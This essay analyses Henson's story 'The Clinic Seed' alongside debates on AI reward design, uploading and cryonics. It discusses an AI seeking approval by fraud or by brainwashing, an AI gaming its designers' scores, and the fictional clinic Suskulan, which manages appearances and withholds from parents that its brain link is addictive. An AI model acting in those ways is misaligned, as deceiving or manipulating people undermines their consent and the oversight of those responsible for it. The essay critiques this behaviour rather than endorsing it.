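An AI that wants people to think well of it can behave well, or it can get them to think so some other way. Yudkowsky and Hibbard, a computer scientist at the University of Wisconsin, argued over a similar problem on SL4 in June 2006 while discussing Hibbard's proposals. Neither mentioned Henson's.

In 2001 Hibbard had proposed teaching simple machines to recognise happiness in human faces, voices and body language. Designers would then hard-wire the result into more intelligent machines as their basic emotional value. In his chapter, Yudkowsky asked whether such a machine would fill the galaxy with tiny molecular pictures of smiling faces. Hibbard objected that a superintelligence would recognise people at least as well as humans do, and would not mistake a molecule for a happy person.

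Yudkowsky replied that such a mistake looks stupid only to someone who already knows what the programmers meant. A young AI cannot make billions of molecular faces, he argued, so nobody gets the chance to teach it that they do not count. By the time it can make them, it is too powerful to correct, and the enormous number of smiles outweighs the programmers' frowns. He thought the problem affected supervised learning in general, in which a program learns from labelled examples, and that Hibbard had offered no algorithm that avoided it.

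Hibbard (2006) dropped the hard-wiring and wanted the machine to keep learning to recognise people and their emotions, but he kept long-term human happiness as its reward. He accused Yudkowsky of confusing a failure of intelligence with a failure of friendliness, and asked him to criticise a stronger version of the proposal. In that version, the AI would read emotions as accurately as any human and understand what makes each person happy in the long run. It would weigh unhappiness more heavily than happiness, and average over people so that it gained nothing by changing their number. It would also count the dead as maximally unhappy, so it would have no reason to kill miserable people.

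Hibbard had a point that smiling faces are a poor test of a machine that can tell a face from a picture. But his conditions do not stop the machine from changing people so that they are easier to make happy. Yudkowsky had described this danger on SL4 in June 2004, in a reply to Michael Roy Ames about collective volition, Yudkowsky's proposal for guiding an AI. He wrote that an AI with the fixed goal of satisfying human wants would alter humans so that their wants were easy to satisfy. He therefore wanted the AI to work from what humanity would decide if it knew more and thought better, instead of trying to increase people's satisfaction.

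The same objection applies to Henson's clinic, perhaps with more force, because it is easier to win someone's good opinion by fraud than to make them happy by fraud. Suskulan already manages appearances. The medical instruments in its cabinet are props, and while it repairs a wounded girl underground, her mother is in the clinic holding the hand of the girl's image. Henson plainly meant these as kindnesses, but an AI that wanted esteem more than it wanted to help would have the same skills.

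Drexler thought ordinary AI development already favoured systems that please people, and that this could do harm without any deception. Developers keep the systems that people like, much as breeders kept the dogs that people liked. He pointed to social media, where algorithms selected to hold people's attention have produced addiction and polarisation while working as intended. He feared that AI that is very good at giving people what they seem to want could weaken their judgment and their ability to act for themselves. If so, Henson's clinic could do harm even if everyone who thought well of it was sincere.

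An AI trained on approval might also learn to please the wrong people. Suppose the clinic's designers had scored its behaviour during training and given high marks for cures that looked impressive. The clinic could have learned to want the designers' high marks instead of the villagers' good opinion. The same behaviour would usually earn both, so people might not notice the difference until the villagers wanted one thing and the designers would have rewarded another.

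### When the AI is stronger than its judges

Byrnes discusses power through a dialogue between a pessimist and an optimist. The pessimist thinks wanting approval keeps people decent because they have roughly equal power and might catch one another out. A superintelligence that wanted admiration could brainwash humans into adoring it, then alter their brains so they could adore it more. It could also come up with lies that nobody would ever detect, so fear of exposure would no longer restrain it.

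Byrnes's optimist answers that approval also produces a kind of pride that does not depend on anyone watching. Some people try to live up to what Jesus, or even a cartoon character, would think of them, without planning to brainwash that figure. The pessimist doubts that such pride would last without real people who can object, since people with unchecked power over others tend to behave badly. The optimist hopes that designers could find whatever makes humans need those objections and adjust it in an AI.

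One advantage of Henson's design here is that the clinic also wants the good opinion of other AIs. An ordinary villager could never catch Suskulan in a lie, but another clinic might. That would help only if the other clinics cared how Suskulan treated the villagers, and the same designers gave them all the same motives.

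## Uploading, cryonics and a world that empties by choice

By the end of "The Clinic Seed", Suskulan has almost no bodies left to heal, because the villagers have moved into its computers. Henson hopes to upload too. In March 2026 he told extropy-chat that he wanted to reach "the upload era" the way Woody Allen joked he wanted to achieve immortality, by not dying. If that failed, Henson wrote, Alcor was the best anyone could do.

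### Cryonics as the fallback

In his 1997 message to sci.nanotech, Henson said it had taken him "a considerable time" to decide against being one of the last people to die. He called cryonics "relatively inexpensive for the chance it offers", but gave neither a price nor odds. He was arguing for a small bet on a very large prize, which can make sense even when the odds are quite poor, but not if they are too low.

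He had also helped freeze about 20 of Alcor's patients. In later years he did the surgery that connects a patient to a heart bypass machine, which pumps protective chemicals through the body before freezing. He did not recommend that level of involvement to everyone.

Robert Eachus, the source of the 2001 date in that message, had considered cryonics and rejected it. He bet that well over half of the people alive on 1 January 2001 would still be alive a thousand years later. Anyone who believed this had less reason to pay to be frozen, though they could still die in an accident.

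In *Chemical Brain Preservation*, Clark (2026) asked Henson whether Alcor should offer to fix brains chemically. Clark argued that brains treated with glutaraldehyde and then cooled show far more detail under an electron microscope than brains preserved by Alcor's current method. The technique had won a prize in 2018 for preserving the connections in a pig's brain. Henson did not know whether it would be better. He called liquid nitrogen without fixation the conservative choice, because people have revived tissue stored that way and nobody has revived chemically fixed tissue. Clark did not care about reviving tissue, since he expected never to have a chemical brain again. The clearest record is best if a preserved brain is only a record for a computer to read, but Henson's choice keeps open the possibility of reviving the original brain.

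### A Manhattan Project or a village clinic

In June 1999 Brian Atkins told the Extropians that he would like to be out in space before the singularity, or at least to have an uploaded copy there to watch from afar. Yudkowsky replied that the last estimate he had seen for uploading was "one person, a Manhattan Project, and 2040", which sounded about right to him. That date assumed that technology kept advancing at its current rate with no singularity first, which Yudkowsky did not expect. He thought uploading was ten times harder than writing a mind from scratch, and joked that he would have an AI running on his pocket calculator a decade before anyone could upload a person. He also thought the first upload would be enough to start a singularity, because its makers could speed it up.

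Henson's story also puts uploading in the 2040s, after AI, but his AI uploads whole villages as a secondary part of its medical work. Hanson's earlier *If Uploads Come First* supposes the opposite order. In it, people copy brains with "little understanding of how the brain works", and the copies then compete for jobs. In Henson's story, an AI looks after the uploads, and some of them live in palaces.

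### How the village empties

In the story by Henson (2007), an organisation called the Foundation gives out "clinic seeds", from which nanomachines build clinics. Two of its workers, Lothar and Mabo, trade one to the elders of a Tamberma village in West Africa for a fetish, a sacred object. By December 2042 the Foundation's teams have planted almost a million seeds, one for every 350 people on a "ravaged" continent. This implies a population of about 350 million, well under half of what Africa had when Henson wrote, so something terrible has happened to the continent before the clinics arrive.

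Suskulan's first patient is a five-year-old boy with a painful tumour caused by parasites. The clinic has already used his DNA to simulate how his body should look at his age. Its machines compare the boy with the simulation and remove the differences, and he is well by noon. Within five months Suskulan has treated everyone in the village, and each visit makes the oldest people slightly younger. When drought ruins the crops, Suskulan puts fat back on people who have grown gaunt. When the rains return, the flood would sweep the houses away if Suskulan had not raised the village.

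In May 2043 the clinic receives an upgrade. Soon afterwards someone shoots a 12-year-old girl, Zaba, through the spine while she works in a garden. Suskulan cools her body underground, maps the circuits of her brain and runs her mind on fast computers while it repairs her. It tells her parents they can speak to her spirit. Zaba spends about 90 days in this "spirit world" while nine or ten pass outside.

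She asks how the healing works, and Suskulan says her language has no words for it. When she asks to learn a language that does, it warns her this will change her and the whole village in ways she cannot foresee and may not like. She agrees, and learns to read in a few hours. She speaks fluent English after 15 of her days and has a rough understanding of nanotechnology after 60.

Before going home, Zaba asks to keep the machines in her brain that connect her to the clinic. Suskulan thinks, "There is nothing so addictive", then agrees. Over the next month the other children aged 5 to 15 get the same connection. Some fake belly pain so their mothers will take them to the clinic, and others slip away on their own. Zaba hides what she has learned from the adults, using mental inhibitions Suskulan has helped her build.

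By December 2045 people with physical bodies are rare in the village, and they are becoming rare farther south as the change spreads along the route the seed planters took. Zaba visits the few families who remain, then returns to the spirit world and does not feel like leaving again. The last family soon follows. Suskulan keeps the empty village swept, and in May 2046 it gathers the elders, some of whom have dozens of simulated servants and companions. It reminds them that they own both the village and the clinic, and asks whether a leopard may sleep in one of the houses. An elder asks whether Suskulan will chase the leopard out when they visit, and Suskulan promises that it will. The leopard lives in the village for the rest of its life, which suggests that few people came back.

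### Whether the person survives the move

Henson thought that being able to return from the uploaded state would help to show that uploading preserves the person. In March 2026 he said he had "muddled" the issue by proposing that people could move to and from that state. He argued that if someone did so and had continuous memory across both states, it would be "hard to deny that a person exists in the uploaded state". Two years earlier he had written that he suspected people would prefer to be uploaded but save their bodies.

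Zaba's recovery is an example of such a return. As she warms up, her brain cells take over from the computers, and her consciousness continues without a break. But the story also reveals a weakness in the test. While Zaba's mind runs on the computers, machines update the memory in her frozen brain, so it would remember 90 days in the spirit world even if nobody had experienced them. Her memories show that the computers processed information as her brain would have, but not that the computers were conscious, which is what a sceptic would dispute.

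Whether the upload is the same person as the original is a separate question. Henson's arrangement makes it easier by having only one version awake at a time. If Suskulan had healed Zaba's body and woken it while the upload was still running, two girls would have had the same claim to be her, and continuous memory would not have settled which of them owned Zaba's garden. Henson may not have minded, since he had once happily imagined many copies of one tourist exploring the Galaxy.

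### A mind running a million times faster

Suskulan could have run Zaba's mind faster still, but did not want her to get too far out of step with her family. Henson doubted that people left to themselves would be so careful. In *Transhumanism and the Human Expansion into Space*, an article for *H+ Magazine*, Henson (2012) argued that uploaded people would race to think faster and that the speed of light would then split them into small communities.

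He put the brain's equivalent clock rate at about 200 cycles a second. A computer running at 200 million cycles a second, which he noted was not fast, could run a mind a million times faster. He thought people would want this because intelligence is sexually attractive, and people seem intelligent partly by thinking faster than the person they want to impress. Everyone would have to speed up just to keep their place. *Re: advantages of uploading*, a 1997 post to the Extropians, had already predicted that competition would push people to run their brains as fast as possible, and called this "too bad" because everything else would seem so slow. Henson's version adds a motive from his evolutionary psychology, so the competition would continue even if nobody had to work for a living.

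To a mind running a million times faster than ours, a one-second delay feels like a million seconds, or about 11.6 days. Some of Henson's own figures for the wait between sending a message and getting a reply are too high:

| Message to and from | Actual delay | Delay as felt | Henson's figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| The other side of the Earth | 0.13 seconds | 1.5 days | 3 days |
| The Moon | 2.6 seconds | 1 month | 2 months |
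| The far side of the Earth's orbit | 33 minutes | 63 years | 2,169 years |
| A spacecraft 10 light years away | 20 years | 20 million years | 20 million years |

The errors barely affect his argument, since a society would struggle to hold together if every reply took 63 years. Henson took two subjective seconds as the longest tolerable delay in a conversation, which limits a community to 300 metres across. He pictured a hollow sphere in the deep ocean, with minds the size of coffee cups packed in a single layer over its surface. It would hold about 28 million people. Each would use 20 kilowatts, a thousand times as much as a living brain, and would need a litre of seawater every second for cooling.

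Each tenfold increase in speed makes the sphere ten times narrower and cuts its population by a factor of a hundred. At 100 million times human speed it would hold only 2,800 people. Henson called this "a physics-enforced oligarchy". However, the speed of light sets only the sphere's width. The population depends on his single layer of minds, which he chose for cooling. If people could fill the whole sphere and still cool it, it would hold about 14 billion.

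Extropians had already worried about delays inside giant computers. In October 1998, Mark Grant asked how fast anyone could think if light took nearly a second to cross their brain. Den Otter suggested that a mind the size of Jupiter could keep its essential self in a small part and use the rest for backup. Henson's article extended the problem from one mind to a whole culture. Henson (2024) reposted the article to extropy-chat in *Upload/Download*, where Resch (2024) agreed with him about planet-sized brains.

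Readers of the magazine version found gaps in Henson's argument. One suggested that fast minds could manage a thousand projects at once instead of waiting for each to finish, and others suggested that people could make themselves more patient. Tim Freeman accepted that each organised community might be small, but pointed out that small communities could keep founding new ones until they filled the universe. This is a good objection to any claim that fast minds would stay at home, but it does not challenge Henson's limit on the size of a single community.

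Uploads do not have to run fast, either. In *Fermi Paradox and Transcension*, Sandberg was not too worried in 2012 that energy or signal delays would force uploads living around a star to run slower than ordinary humans. Henson made his conclusion conditional on humanity taking "the speed-up route". In a second message on the day he reposted the article, he speculated that the dimming of a distant star, which astronomers generally attribute to dust, might come from an alien data centre about 2.5 light-seconds across. A reply from its far edge would take five seconds, so beings as impatient as Henson's uploads would have to think more slowly than humans to live there.

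The speed also affects whether people can come back in practice. Resch had remarked that a few minutes of dancing in physical rain would mean years away from family and friends for a fast upload. At a million to one, an hour outside lasts 114 years for everyone left inside, compared with about ten hours at Zaba's speed. A village of fast uploads could therefore keep its right to return but never find it worth using.

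### Were the villagers harmed?

If uploading preserves people, it has killed nobody in the village. The villagers have escaped disease, hunger and gunfire, and they still own their houses. Suskulan asks their permission before it lets in a leopard. In their old life, parasites had killed children. An outsider who wanted them to go back to that life so that humans would live on the land would be asking them to suffer for his own sense of what is fitting. Hardly anyone returned, perhaps simply because they liked where they were.

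However, Suskulan controlled the information that villagers needed to give consent. *The Journal of Geoethical Nanotechnology* published the story in the same issue as an article by Martine Rothblatt (2007), who wrote that a highly advanced being would never adversely affect others without their informed consent. Zaba was 12, and machines in her brain had been calming her when she first woke in the spirit world. She alone answered a warning that concerned the whole village. When she asked to keep the connection, Suskulan did not tell her that it was addictive. Suskulan then gave the same connection to children as young as five, some of whose mothers thought they were treating a bellyache.

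Rothblatt also wanted someone independent to monitor and enforce the terms of consent. Suskulan reports to other clinics and to humans, but nobody replies to its report on Zaba, perhaps because there are too many reports to read. The elders own the clinic but cannot inspect it, and their lives now depend on its computers.

Even well-informed choices can add up to something that few people wanted. In a made-up example, a village has ten families. One wants to leave whatever happens, the second will leave once one family has gone, the third once two have gone, and so on. All ten leave, although nine would have stayed in a full village. Each family chose freely, but the last one's only alternative to the spirit world was living in an empty village.

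The case for harm is strongest for the children. Suskulan knew something about the connection that would have mattered to any parent, and didn't tell the adults. If it had told them and they had still moved, it would be hard to say the empty village harmed them.

Henson's later comments mostly support respecting the choice. He expected people to prefer the uploaded state, thought it hard to deny that they would still exist in it, and wanted to live long enough to join them. But he also had Suskulan think of addiction just before saying yes, and in 1987 he had listed among the dangers ahead a nanotechnological drug that left people content and without ambition. In November 2025 he was still asking how the clinic's motives could go wrong. He seems to have been comfortable with the villagers living as uploads but less sure about the AI that uploaded them.
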